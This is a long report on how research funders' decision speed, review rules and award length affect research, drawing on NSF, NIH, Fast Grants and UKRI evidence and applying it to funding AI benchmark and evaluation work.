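NSF takes about six months on average to decide on a proposal. The figures below come from NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Average months to decision | Proposals decided within 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.83 | 65% |
| 2022 | 5.80 | 66% |
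| 2023 | 5.60 | 70% |
| 2024 | 5.87 | 66% |
| 2025 | 6.49 | 55% |

For fiscal 2026 and 2027, NSF's target is to decide proposals in an average of six months or less. Its previous target was for the share of proposals decided within six months, and it met that only once from 2021 to 2024. An average is easier to understand but can hide long waits. If NSF decided 70% of proposals in four and a half months and the other 30% in nine and a half, it would meet its target with an average of exactly six months. NSF's other aim, to answer 75% of applicants within six months, would guard against this.

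The average also covers only part of funding latency. According to the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the six-month period starts at the deadline or when the proposal arrives, whichever is later, and ends when a division director acts on the programme officer's recommendation. It excludes the months when the call is open and the time spent on award processing and hiring. A university that spends money before NSF issues the award does so at its own risk.

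Unsuccessful applications add more time. With an average of 2.3 proposals per award, a group that submits them one after another at the 2025 pace would wait about 15 months for decisions before winning an award. Rewriting proposals and waiting for new deadlines would take further time.

The 2025 average is the worst of the five years, and staff losses may be part of the reason. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* that by February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because people had accepted an offer to resign. The losses can explain only part of the slowdown, since almost half of fiscal 2025 had passed before they began. NSF's management says it has cut layers of hierarchy to speed up decisions and intends to start hiring again. That will take time, because hiring someone took NSF an average of 123 days in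 fiscal 2025, which it aims to cut to 80.

### Fewer reviewers and smaller grants

NSF changed its review rules on 15 December 2025. A proposal now needs at least two outside reviews instead of three, and staff no longer have to convene a panel of experts, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, a newsletter article from COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

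Asking for two reviews instead of three could reduce delays. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of replying on time, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two reviewers and 51% with three. Optional panels also remove the need to find a date that suits everyone. Asking for fewer reviewers probably saves the most time in a field like AI evaluation, where NSF struggles to find reviewers at all.

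The main objection is that decisions become less reliable. If reviewers' scores vary independently, the average of two scores has a standard error about 22% larger than the average of three, so luck plays a larger part in who wins. How much this matters depends on how well reviewers can predict good research, which studies of US biomedical grants have tried to measure. NSF's rules also limit the panel summary for unsuccessful applicants to three to five sentences. Two days after the rules took effect, the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, recommended more detailed reviews. A typical group has to apply more than once, so short feedback could add more time than a faster review saves.

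Using fewer outside reviews also gives more weight to the judgment of NSF's own staff, who work under political leadership. COSSA reports that NSF, at the Trump administration's direction, has banned and defunded grants focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. An evaluation that embarrasses a favoured company or contradicts government policy could face similar pressure. The change is limited, though, because NSF staff have always made the decisions, with outside reviewers only advising them. The National Science Board has also recommended changes to make the review process more transparent and accountable.

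NSF programme officers can already approve RAPID grants for urgent work and EAGER grants for untested ideas without outside review, though a superior must agree. These grants are large enough for some benchmarks. TheAgentCompany took 3,000 hours of work, which at $100 an hour, including overheads, would cost $300,000, the RAPID limit since NSF raised it in 2025. A programme officer would still have to accept that a saturated benchmark is an urgent problem, which most people would not think of first. EAGER fits a new kind of test better than a new version of an old one.

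RAPID and EAGER replaced Small Grants for Exploratory Research, a scheme NSF ran from 1990 until 2009 that also let programme officers make awards without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander evaluated the scheme in 2013 using citation counts, interviews and a survey. They concluded that it had supported research with transformative results, and that programme officers had spent far less on it than the rules allowed. The first finding is open to doubt, since people who received the money had reason to speak well of it and programme officers may have chosen researchers who would have done well anyway. The second finding matters more for speed. NSF has been able to make quick grants for more than 35 years, so the limit may be how willing its staff are to use that power, since an officer who approves a failed project without reviewers has nobody to share the blame.

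NSF now encourages researchers to ask for such grants more often. In August 2026, it published 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion in total that invited researchers to use its short grants to test new ideas quickly and to request awards of up to five years where the science justifies it. Few of the calls suit AI evaluation. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists only one from the computing directorate, Expeditions in Computing, which is for ambitious, long-term research agendas.

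NSF also plans to use many of the calls to test whether changes in proposal design, award length, review method and funding speed lead to better and more ambitious research. To test the effect of speed, it would have to assign similar proposals at random to a fast or a slow process. Otherwise, the most urgent or promising projects might end up in the fast one. It also needs a way to measure results, but it is still designing a framework for assessing the impact of its awards and plans to pilot it in fiscal 2027. Convincing results could therefore take several years, by which time AI evaluators will have replaced many of today's benchmarks.

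### Paying by milestone: X-Labs

X-Labs departs further from the standard grant. NSF has announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, who will be paid as they reach agreed milestones. NSF will use a type of contract called an "other transaction", which is exempt from many of the rules on ordinary grants. The first two topics are scientific instruments and quantum technology, and NSF has promised more topics.

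NSF first described the idea in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs. According to *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025), it planned to give each team $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. It would pick two to four teams per topic for a nine-month first phase and continue with one or two. Each lab would therefore cost at least $40 million, twice what NSF planned to spend on the whole Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. AI was among the possible topics, but NSF has not chosen it so far.

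The trial's nine-month length would suit AI evaluation, since the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 in about that time. Much would depend on how NSF worded the milestones. If it paid for 1,000 finished questions, a team could collect the money for a test that leading systems had already mastered. NSF could instead pay only if the best current systems scored below some level on the day of delivery. That would reward a team for keeping the test up to date, but it would also reward faulty questions, which lower every system's score. Independent experts would therefore have to check the answers.

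Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, had proposed 25 such labs for AI in science. He told Zhang that large, flexible awards would free researchers from constantly seeking permission or preparing the next application. He also saw two difficulties. A bigger award makes it more important to pick the right team, and NSF has to supervise the labs without taking away the freedom that justifies them.

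Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT who studies research funding, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* replies that charities have already tested the model. Convergent Research, a non-profit, has launched ten temporary research organisations with hundreds of millions of dollars in private support, and the article credits such organisations with the largest map yet of how drugs bind to their targets and a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. Its author helped to promote the model and selects its successes without comparing them with what ordinary grants would have achieved for the same money. The larger weakness is that private funders paid for all of these successes, so they show that independent labs can work but not that a government can run them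 as well, which is what Azoulay doubts.

Other critics worry that X-Labs will take money from universities. The article responds that the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate and amounts to about 2% of the agency's funding. Using that budget protects other directorates' grants, but the technology directorate could have spent the money on something else.

Accountability is also a concern, because the labs will have unusual independence while the administration wants more control over research grants. The article recommends judging the labs by public reports of what NSF funded and what the labs produced, without requiring approval at each step. For a lab that tests AI systems, too little independence may be the more serious risk. Whoever decides whether a team has reached a milestone can withhold payment, so a lab that published an unwelcome result could lose its funding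 sooner than a university group that already has a multi-year NSF grant.

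## What delay, peer review and grant length do to research: evidence from US biomedical grants

NSF is still planning its experiments on funding speed and award length, but economists have already studied both at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH publishes records of its grants since 1985 and the papers they supported, which makes it easier to study than most agencies. It mostly funds biology and medicine, so the findings apply to AI evaluation only where the work is similar.

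### The R01 grant and its renewal

NIH's main grant is the R01, which gives a scientist enough money to run an independent laboratory. It usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist has to compete to renew it. Renewals can keep a project going for decades. One ran on R01 money from 1996 to 2017 with a one-year gap.

A panel of about 20 scientists reviews each NIH application. Two to five of them read it closely and open the discussion, and then every member scores it from 1 (best) to 9. According to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) in *Choose Your Moments*, NIH averages the scores, and its institutes fund applications in order of average score, best first, until the money runs out. The institutes depart from that order about 5% of the time.

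In 2015, NIH funded 34.5% of applications to renew existing projects and 16.1% of applications for new ones, according to *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025). In *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that researchers spend more than three months writing an R01 grant application and wait another 8 to 20 months for the money, partly because review panels meet only three times a year.

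### Slow starts, interruptions and short awards

Complaints about slow funding often mix up problems that need different remedies. One is a slow start, such as the grid group's ten-month wait, when a team has an idea but no money or staff yet. The team mainly loses time, and a faster decision would save some of it.

An interruption is a gap between the end of one award and the start of the next. The group must still pay its staff every month, so it needs an early decision on its renewal or other money to cover the gap.

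A short award, such as an NSF RAPID grant, may start promptly and pay reliably, but it ends before the team can finish anything ambitious, and faster review doesn't make it longer.

Interruptions in funding are the easiest of these problems to study, because a lab's accounts show when the money stopped and what happened next. A team still waiting for its first grant leaves few records, so there is less evidence on how a delayed start affects research.

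### What an interruption costs

In *Science, interrupted* (2023), the economist Wei Yang Tham used payment records from 31 universities to study what labs do when an R01 grant runs out and its renewal is late. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but a little over 20% of the renewals came more than 30 days after the old funding ended. Tham compared changes in spending at these interrupted labs with changes at labs whose renewals came on time. This method, difference-in-differences, removes constant differences between the two groups and the usual fall in spending as a grant nears its end.

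Among labs with only one R01, interrupted labs spent 52% less than uninterrupted labs over a 16-month period that began three months before the grant ended, and 96% less in the worst month. Their spending caught up about nine months after the grant ended. Part of the early gap arose because labs with prompt renewals could start spending the new money up to 90 days early. Labs with several R01s kept their spending roughly steady, since they could pay people from another grant.

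Labs spend most of the money on staff. A year before its grant ended, the median lab with one R01 had four employees and spent $17,100 a month, and the median spending on staff was $13,900. In the month after the grant ended, interrupted labs with one R01 paid about 87% fewer people from their NIH grants than other labs did. Some of the people who lost NIH pay were probably paid with university money, which the records do not cover. However, a university administrator told Tham that universities are less willing to cover salaries than items such as live animals.

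Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 labs with a single R01. A funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a person had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years.

Most of the rise was among postdocs and graduate students, at 6 points, while faculty members were unaffected. About half of the people who dropped out seem to have left the country, since they did not appear in the 2020 census. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues in uninterrupted labs. Tham and colleagues also followed about 13,500 people in labs with several R01s and found no effect on their jobs or pay.

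Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, so a funder can't prevent the harm just by keeping delays fairly short. One lab head said a technician had already taken another job by the time the money came. Another lab head's university had to give staff six months' warning if funding was uncertain, so the lab could lose people even when the renewal arrived on time.

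NIH did not delay grants at random, but differences in lab quality probably don't explain why labs that waited longer lost more people. Interrupted labs with a single R01 had been publishing more than the others, about 12 papers a year compared with 9, and the results held when Tham and colleagues accounted for how often each lab had to resubmit its application. Labs with several grants showed no effect, which also suggests that lack of money was the cause. Both studies leave out labs that never won a renewal, so they measure only the effect of waiting for money that did arrive.

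The effect on research output is much less clear. Tham found no significant change in the number of papers or their citations, but considers the estimates too imprecise to settle the question. For labs with one R01, the estimated change in papers was 0.2%, with a standard error of about 1.6%, which makes a very large loss unlikely. Labs may spend the gap writing up old results, and any papers they lose would have appeared over several later years.

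Some causes of delay lie outside NIH. When Congress passes the federal budget late, NIH may hold back new and renewed grants until it knows how much it can spend, but its institutes react differently. In fiscal 1996, a year with two government shutdowns, more than 40% of renewals at the National Cancer Institute came over 30 days late, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

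Delays became a problem again in 2026. Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) attributes them to a shutdown in autumn 2025 that held up review meetings for months, the loss of thousands of staff, and new software that scans proposals for terms such as "gender" and "vaccination refusal". Some applicants had to rework proposals that the software flagged.

The findings on staff probably carry over to AI evaluation, because building a benchmark also depends largely on people's work. Engineers who can build benchmarks may be even quicker to leave than biologists, since AI companies want the same skills. Unlike the biomedical staff, they would probably earn more after leaving, so their departure would mainly hurt the public project. A team with several grants, like the one behind OR-Bench, should be safer, but a new evaluation group may have only one grant.

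The findings on publications apply less well to AI evaluation. A biology lab can lose three months and still publish its results years later with little harm. The median late renewal at NIH left a gap of 88 days, more than half the time that ARC-AGI-3 stayed useful on the adapted harness. A benchmark team that stopped replacing questions for that long could return to a saturated test, and a count of its papers would not show the damage.

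### How well reviewers predict results

Peer review takes time, so it matters how much reviewers' judgement adds. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. NIH converts each panel's scores into percentiles, with lower being better. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, previous grants, experience and university. If reviewers had only rewarded famous applicants, the scores would have predicted little after these adjustments.

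The scores still predicted results. In Li and Agha's estimates, a grant scoring *s* percentile points worse than another is expected to receive exp(−0.0158*s*) times as many citations. A grant scoring one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, is expected to produce 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The last figure is evidence against the common complaint that panels overlook the best ideas.

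But a score is a poor predictor of any one grant's results. The median grant in the study led to 116 citations and the mean was 291, because a few grants were cited far more than the rest. Other researchers reanalysed the same data for grants scoring in the top 20 percentiles, and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If results followed a bell curve, the better-scored of two grants whose scores were one standard deviation apart would do better only about 52 or 53 times in 100. Better-scored grants can still do better on average, since a small advantage adds up over thousands of grants.

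Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so they could not show whether NIH had rejected better projects. One hint comes from the roughly 1% of grants funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile, which would normally have ruled them out. These grants drew more citations than their scores predicted, presumably because NIH staff had seen something in them that the panels missed. Agencies whose programme managers choose projects rely much more heavily on this kind of judgement, but these few exceptions are weak evidence for doing so routinely.

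In these results, scores predict so little among proposals good enough to win funding that NSF's decision to require two outside reviews instead of three probably does little harm. Reviewers may be much better at spotting hopeless proposals, but a study of funded grants can't measure that. The Federation of American Scientists also points to research reviews that found shorter, simpler applications have minimal effects on who gets funded. That makes a shortened process look less risky, though it doesn't show that either process funds the right people.

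Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in AI evaluation. Researchers can keep citing a benchmark long after leading systems have saturated it, or after someone finds serious faults in it. A good panel for evaluation grants would have to judge how long a test will remain informative. The NIH data don't show whether experts can do this, and the forecasts by the makers of ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam suggest it is hard.

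### Whether review penalises risk

Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist, and Wesley Greenblatt studied which holders of NIH R01 grants won renewals. Their sample covers 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. They measured each project's risk in four ways, all based on the papers it had produced in the earlier period. The table shows how much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth.

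| Sign of risk-taking | How Azoulay and Greenblatt measured it | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | Distance between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work without citing its sources | 11.1 points |
| Change of direction | Share of topic combinations new to the scientist | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of topic combinations that no similar grant holder was studying | 4.0 points |

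The penalty was generally larger for scientists on their first R01 and for work on newer topics, where reviewers have the least reason to be confident about what will fail. Scientists who proposed a change of direction in their grants and then made it also won fewer renewals. But grants were more likely to be renewed if their papers combined topics that had first appeared together in the field only recently. Panels seem to like new subjects but to be wary of scientists who depart from their own past work or from their colleagues'.

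A penalty for risk may be justified, because risky projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty is too large, since among renewed grants the riskier ones led to papers that were cited more often in patents. If panels held every project to the same standard, the risky projects they renewed should have done no better than the safe ones. The evidence on extreme results is mixed, because the pattern reversed after they adjusted for how productive the earlier grant had been.

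Their method has two main weaknesses. They define risk as a choice the scientist makes beforehand but measure it from the project's results, so a project that did badly for ordinary reasons can look like a risky one. They also could not see applications, so some scientists they count as refused may never have applied. They describe their results as associations, not causal effects. Azoulay proposed in a 2023 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that NIH use its records of unfunded applications to check the finding and run randomised trials of changes to its review process.

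In an experiment, *Peer review* (2022) gave 605 NIH reviewers invented comments on a proposal and varied how risky the applicant and the approach appeared. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. Because the researchers controlled the comments, this result is better evidence of cause than the renewal data, although no funding depended on the scores.

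The way an agency combines the scores may add to the caution. Carson and colleagues asked 313 biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to rank projects, showing them 30 invented review scores for each. The scientists preferred projects with higher average scores, but they also favored those whose scores varied more. On average, they would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower if the variance was 1 higher.

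Suppose ten reviewers score two projects on a scale where 9 is best. Project A gets two 8s and eight 7s, an average of 7.2 with a variance of 0.16. Project B gets 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 7.0 with a variance of 3.2. NIH's rule ranks A first. Under the scientists' preferences, B gets a bonus of about 0.3 for the extra disagreement among reviewers, which outweighs the 0.2 difference in averages, so B would rank first. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences would change 5% to 10% of funding decisions.

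A second experiment, with 250 other scientists, tested the effect of budget size. Participants dropped the projects that reviewers disagreed about when an imaginary budget shrank, but did not add more of them when it grew. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed either experiment, and those who did may be unusually interested in reforming peer review. The experiments show that experienced scientists would like to fund more controversial projects, but not whether those projects turn out better.

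A bias of this kind could be especially harmful in AI evaluation. A team that keeps up with new kinds of AI system has to change its subject often, which Azoulay and Greenblatt call pivoting. A test that proves too easy, or that a model passes by a trick its designers did not foresee, also looks like a failure at renewal time, even though other evaluators can learn from it what to avoid. These studies do not cover panels for computing grants, so this argument assumes that those panels behave like NIH's.

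### What longer awards change

The best-known evidence for long awards comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. It chooses scientists instead of projects, tolerates early failure and leaves scientists free to change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared its scientists with others who had similar records but depended on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the sample included 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the study followed them until 2006.

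The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their research moved further into new subjects. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, and looked at how each group's work changed over time. This accounts for differences visible in a scientist's record, but not fully for what the institute's selectors may have learned from interviews or references, such as signs that a scientist was about to do something remarkable.

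Even if the awards caused the improvement, the study can't show which feature was responsible, because Howard Hughes scientists get longer funding, more freedom, more tolerance of failure and a prestigious appointment all at once. An agency that copied only the longer funding might get little of the benefit.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length by asking academic researchers how hypothetical grants, with size and duration varied at random, would change their plans. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Those without tenure presumably still need results before their next job application, however long the grant lasts. The effects were small, and researchers would give up very little money for more time.

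Answers about imaginary grants may not match what people do with real ones, and only about 3% of those invited to the survey replied. Still, the results suggest another reading of the Howard Hughes study. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than how the winners behave. A long, generous award may mostly attract scientists who are already adventurous. That would help the funder offering it, but other scientists would not become bolder if every funder did the same.

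Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham think much of the racing in science is competition for resources, so this may be a benefit in biology. It could be a drawback in AI evaluation, where tests become outdated quickly. Many evaluation engineers also lack tenure, and longer grants did not make untenured researchers in this survey more willing to take risks.

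### Quick starts and short horizons

A rapid grant gets a team working sooner, but because it is short, the team must apply for more money almost at once. Consider a team that has a one-year award and spends the first three months hiring. If the next decision takes six months and the paperwork another month, the team has to apply by the end of month five to avoid a gap in funding, with only two months of work to show. The table shows how many months of work a team could complete before reapplying, for different award lengths and decision times.

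| Length of award | Six-month decision | Ten-day decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | about 8 |
| 2 years | 14 | about 20 |
| 3 years | 26 | about 32 |

Slow decisions make short awards much worse but do little harm to three-year awards. The worst combination is a quick decision on the first grant and a six-month decision on its renewal. The team starts early but must then apply for renewal with almost no results, so it has good reason to choose a project that is certain to produce something within weeks.

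The same pressure affects which projects teams choose, even when renewals are quick. Suppose a new kind of test has a one-in-three chance of working, and the team needs a year to find out. On a one-year award, it has a one-in-three chance of a result to show at renewal. On a three-year award, it can try three ideas in turn, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Adding new questions to an existing benchmark would almost certainly produce a result on either award, so a cautious team with one year will do that, while a team with three years can risk trying new kinds of test.

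A funder could get a similar effect with short awards if it renewed teams whose ideas had failed for good reasons. Azoulay and Greenblatt's results suggest that NIH panels do not reliably do this. The funder would need reviewers who can tell a sensible failure from a careless one, and Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the two can look identical afterwards.

Longer awards also protect teams from delays in the agency's budget. When Congress passes the budget late, NIH's new and renewed grants tend to start late too, but Tham and colleagues found no such pattern for grants already under way. If each renewal had a 20% chance of coming more than a month late, roughly NIH's rate, and the delays were independent, a team funded by four consecutive one-year awards would have a 49% chance of at least one such delay across its three renewals. A team with a single four-year award would not need a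 renewal until the end of the four years.

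## Rapid grants in the COVID-19 pandemic: Fast Grants and UK Research and Innovation

The NIH studies measure the effects of delay, but not how quickly a funder could decide if it had to. COVID-19 gave funders a reason to decide faster. Fast Grants, a privately funded American scheme, cut peer review to a few minutes per application. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, kept most of its usual review process and tried to speed it up.

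### A decision in 48 hours

Fast Grants began in March 2020 with a five-minute phone call between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to Fortune (2023). Researchers were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to the new virus, and the two men thought NIH was moving too slowly. The scheme opened on 7 April, about ten days after they had the idea.

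Fast Grants designed its application form to take less than half an hour. Scientists, including those outside the United States, could ask for between $10,000 and $500,000. The rules in its *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* required applicants to lead a research group at an academic institution, to be working already on a project that could help within six months, and to need more money to finish it.

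The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in a week. Over the whole of 2020 they received more than 6,000, raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants. According to *What we learned doing fast grants*, the founders' own account on the website of the venture capital firm a16z, twenty scientists, most of them early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing. That is 400 to 800 hours in total, or an average of four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every funded application, so the others must have received even less attention.

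The founders of Fast Grants looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, and did not require reviewers to agree. Suppose each of three reviewers, judging independently, has a 40% chance of championing an unusual but excellent project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but the chance that all three do is only 6%. The same rule lets in more bad projects. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of championing a poor project, at least one will do so 14% of the time, while all three almost never will. The founders accepted this because they worried more about missing important work than about looking silly.

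Fast Grants made more than 130 grants with a 48-hour review. When it reopened in July, it allowed 14 days, because many of the obvious projects had already started and the remaining ones needed closer study. The two-day review worked best when there was a backlog of good ideas that experts could recognise quickly.

The 48 hours are not directly comparable with NSF's six months because Fast Grants funded only people who were already at work, so its winners mostly didn't need to recruit a team before starting. The electricity grid group in the earlier example had no staff and would not have qualified. If it had already employed its engineers, it could have published in under eight months (a 14-day decision, six months of building and one of writing up), compared with 20 under a standard grant. Three months of hiring would have raised the total to nearly eleven.

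Fast Grants winners had to send a monthly update of as little as one paragraph and could move the money to any other plausible COVID-19 research. In AI evaluation, that freedom would let a team replace its tasks as soon as a new model made them too easy.

### What the winners said

The founders later polled 81 recipients, fewer than a third of the total. Of these, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

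The people who gave these answers were judging their own funder, so they had reason to be grateful and perhaps to hope for more money. It is also hard to know what you would have done without a grant. The founders suspect that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the scheme brought forward some quite important work by about six months. A stronger test would be to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out and see how many did the work anyway. There were more than 5,700 unsuccessful applications, so there would have been plenty of people to ask.

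Fast Grants funded a Yale team that showed a saliva test could work as well as a nasal swab, and its grants to sequencing laboratories helped raise American tracking of new variants about sixfold in early 2021. The founders don't think the program affected when vaccines arrived, and they say many grants led to nothing useful, as would happen under any method of funding.

Fast funding also did little when something else delayed the work. The founders funded several American trials of existing drugs and were disappointed that very few took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. Most AI benchmarks need no such approval, so faster funding should help them more. But a team that needs special access to an unreleased model could face a similar wait for a company's permission.

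The founders of Fast Grants gave a large share of their grants to people at the 20 leading universities, though they had not planned to and had expected those researchers to have plenty of money already. The reviewers also came from top universities and laboratories, so it is difficult to tell whether the best projects were there or whether reviewers with only a few minutes to spare chose familiar names.

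### Britain's ten-day target

On 23 January 2020, Robin Shattock of Imperial College London emailed the head of the Medical Research Council (MRC), one of the nine councils that make up UKRI. Shattock thought his team could quickly develop a vaccine with funding. Leaders of the MRC tell the story in Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues (2021), *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*. Within days, the MRC had agreed a joint call for proposals with the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research for the health service. The call opened on 4 February. The MRC was told to say nothing on 31 January because Britain left the European Union that day.

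The first call closed after nine days, and a panel met 18 days later to judge 58 applications. Panels for the second call judged 213 applications 19 days after the deadline. The two calls gave about £25 million to 26 projects. These included RECOVERY, a large hospital trial which found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives, and the early trials of the Oxford vaccine.

The MRC could move this fast partly because it had run emergency calls for Ebola and Zika and used them as a model. Fast Grants had a similar advantage because it used the staff and systems of Emergent Ventures, an existing quick-grant programme at George Mason University.

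From the end of March to the end of June, the MRC and NIHR accepted applications continuously, held weekly panels, and aimed to decide on each application within ten days. They received about 650 applications and made 52 awards worth about £46 million. In a later survey, no award holder from the joint calls reported waiting more than ten weeks, but this doesn't show that the funders met their ten-day target.

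The low success rate was not due to lack of money. Chinnery and colleagues think the short form encouraged weaker applications, and that some researchers tried to present their existing work as urgent. The founders of Fast Grants, by contrast, were pleased with the quality of the applications they received. One possible reason is that Fast Grants limited who could apply, which removed many unsuitable projects before review. The founders also had no earlier applications to compare these with, whereas the MRC staff had years of ordinary ones.

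### Six weeks that became ten

UKRI's wider programme, the Agile Call, opened on 31 March 2020 and accepted projects on any effect of the pandemic, from school closures to air quality. UKRI first promised a decision in two weeks and later changed that to six. Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19*, surveyed award holders across the main calls about how long they had waited. At most 40% had an answer within six weeks, and more than a third waited over ten. About a quarter waited roughly as long as in normal times, when UKRI takes around four months. Nearly all the longest waits were on the Agile Call.

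UKRI commissioned the review from Technopolis, a consultancy, but had no permission to share unsuccessful applicants' contact details. The survey therefore covers only grant winners and does not measure how long rejected applicants waited for a decision.

| Scheme | Target for a decision | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later 14 days | over 6,000 | over 260 |
| MRC and NIHR rolling call | 10 days | about 650 | 52 |
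| UKRI Agile Call | 2 weeks, later 6 weeks | 4,010 | 515 |

One cause of the delays was the number of applications. UKRI's main COVID-19 calls drew 6,363, more than a third of what it normally receives in a year, and much of the work fell within two or three months. Reviewing proposals faster doesn't help much if they still arrive faster than the council can review them. Suppose a council can review 300 proposals a month and receives 600 a month for three months. It will then have 900 waiting, and the next applicant will wait three months even if reviewers keep up their pace.

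Kolarz and colleagues attribute a large part of the delay to a shortage of approved money. UKRI had committed its initial £50 million by summer and asked the government for permission to move another £177 million from elsewhere in its budget. UKRI's executive committee signed off the request on 23 July, and the business ministry and its minister agreed by 17 August. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, took until 28 September to approve £120 million. Meanwhile, UKRI could not fund well over 100 applications that had passed review. Long waits became much more common after July even though applications had peaked in April and May, which supports the view that the Treasury's decision contributed to the delay.

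The grants software was another problem because it could not handle a call covering all nine councils without weeks or months of changes. UKRI instead ran the early calls by email, with Word documents and spreadsheets. Consultants had told UKRI in 2018 that the system was out of date. Replacing it earlier might not have saved much time, though, because staff reported only slight improvement when UKRI went back to the system in August 2020.

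UKRI had more control over its method of review, which it sped up but hardly simplified. It put about three quarters of applications through full review. One council rejected 31% of its applications at an initial check, while another rejected only 4%. Some staff complained that a request for £10,000 went through the same process as one for £1 million. To get three reviews in time, they sometimes had to approach 20 or 30 people instead of the usual four or five, partly because so many experts were applying for grants themselves. AI evaluation could have the same difficulty, because it has few reviewers and many of them would apply to a popular call.

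The speed was hard on UKRI's staff. In a survey of 93 administrators, many wrote of burnout and exhaustion, and some councils rotated people who could no longer cope. About 40% said the workload was unsustainable but had not made the assessments less sound. Award holders also rated the review highly, so UKRI seems to have maintained its quality largely by overworking staff.

### Review that is shorter as well as faster

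Some other public funders did not use outside reviewers for small, urgent grants. The Dutch research council launched a scheme offering up to €50,000 per project, judged the applications with its own staff, and finished within two weeks. Canada's National Research Council relied partly on internal expertise for grants of up to C$100,000. NSF used its existing RAPID grants. Germany's main research funder kept a shorter review, which it concluded was still too slow for an emergency.

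The funders that bypassed review later said that quality had not suffered, according to Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues' (2023) *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19*, which drew on interviews and the funders' own monitoring. These funders were assessing their own decisions, as Fast Grants' founders were. The grants were also small, which limited the damage a bad choice could do.

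UKRI adopted a similar approach only in January 2021, after the Agile Call had closed. Its Urgency Grants offered up to £80,000 for three to six months, and applicants first submitted a single page explaining why the work was urgent. The scheme received 103 applications and had made ten awards by the time of the 2021 review.

Short proposals can also work outside an emergency. In a 2015 paper, Adrian Barnett and colleagues studied an Australian funder of health services research that asked for proposals of fewer than 1,200 words. A committee sorted the proposals and interviewed the best applicants, and all applicants had an answer within eight weeks of the deadline. Across four rounds in 2012 and 2013, the funder received 228 eligible proposals, and applicants spent an average of seven days on each.

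The time applicants collectively spend per award equals the time spent on each proposal divided by the success rate. In the Australian scheme, the success rate rose from 6% to 16%, so the time per award fell from about 117 days to 44. Fast Grants funded about 4% of its applications, but each took only half an hour, so applicants spent about 12 hours per award. A short form therefore wastes much less of applicants' time when the success rate is low, but reviewers still have to read every application.

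Barnett and colleagues measured how the process ran but not whether it picked good research, and they had no comparison group. Another 2015 study, by Danielle Herbert, Barnett and others, came closer to measuring this. They gave 72 proposals that Australia's national medical research council was already judging to smaller groups of reviewers, who read nine pages of each instead of about 100. Their funding decisions matched the official panel's 72% to 74% of the time.

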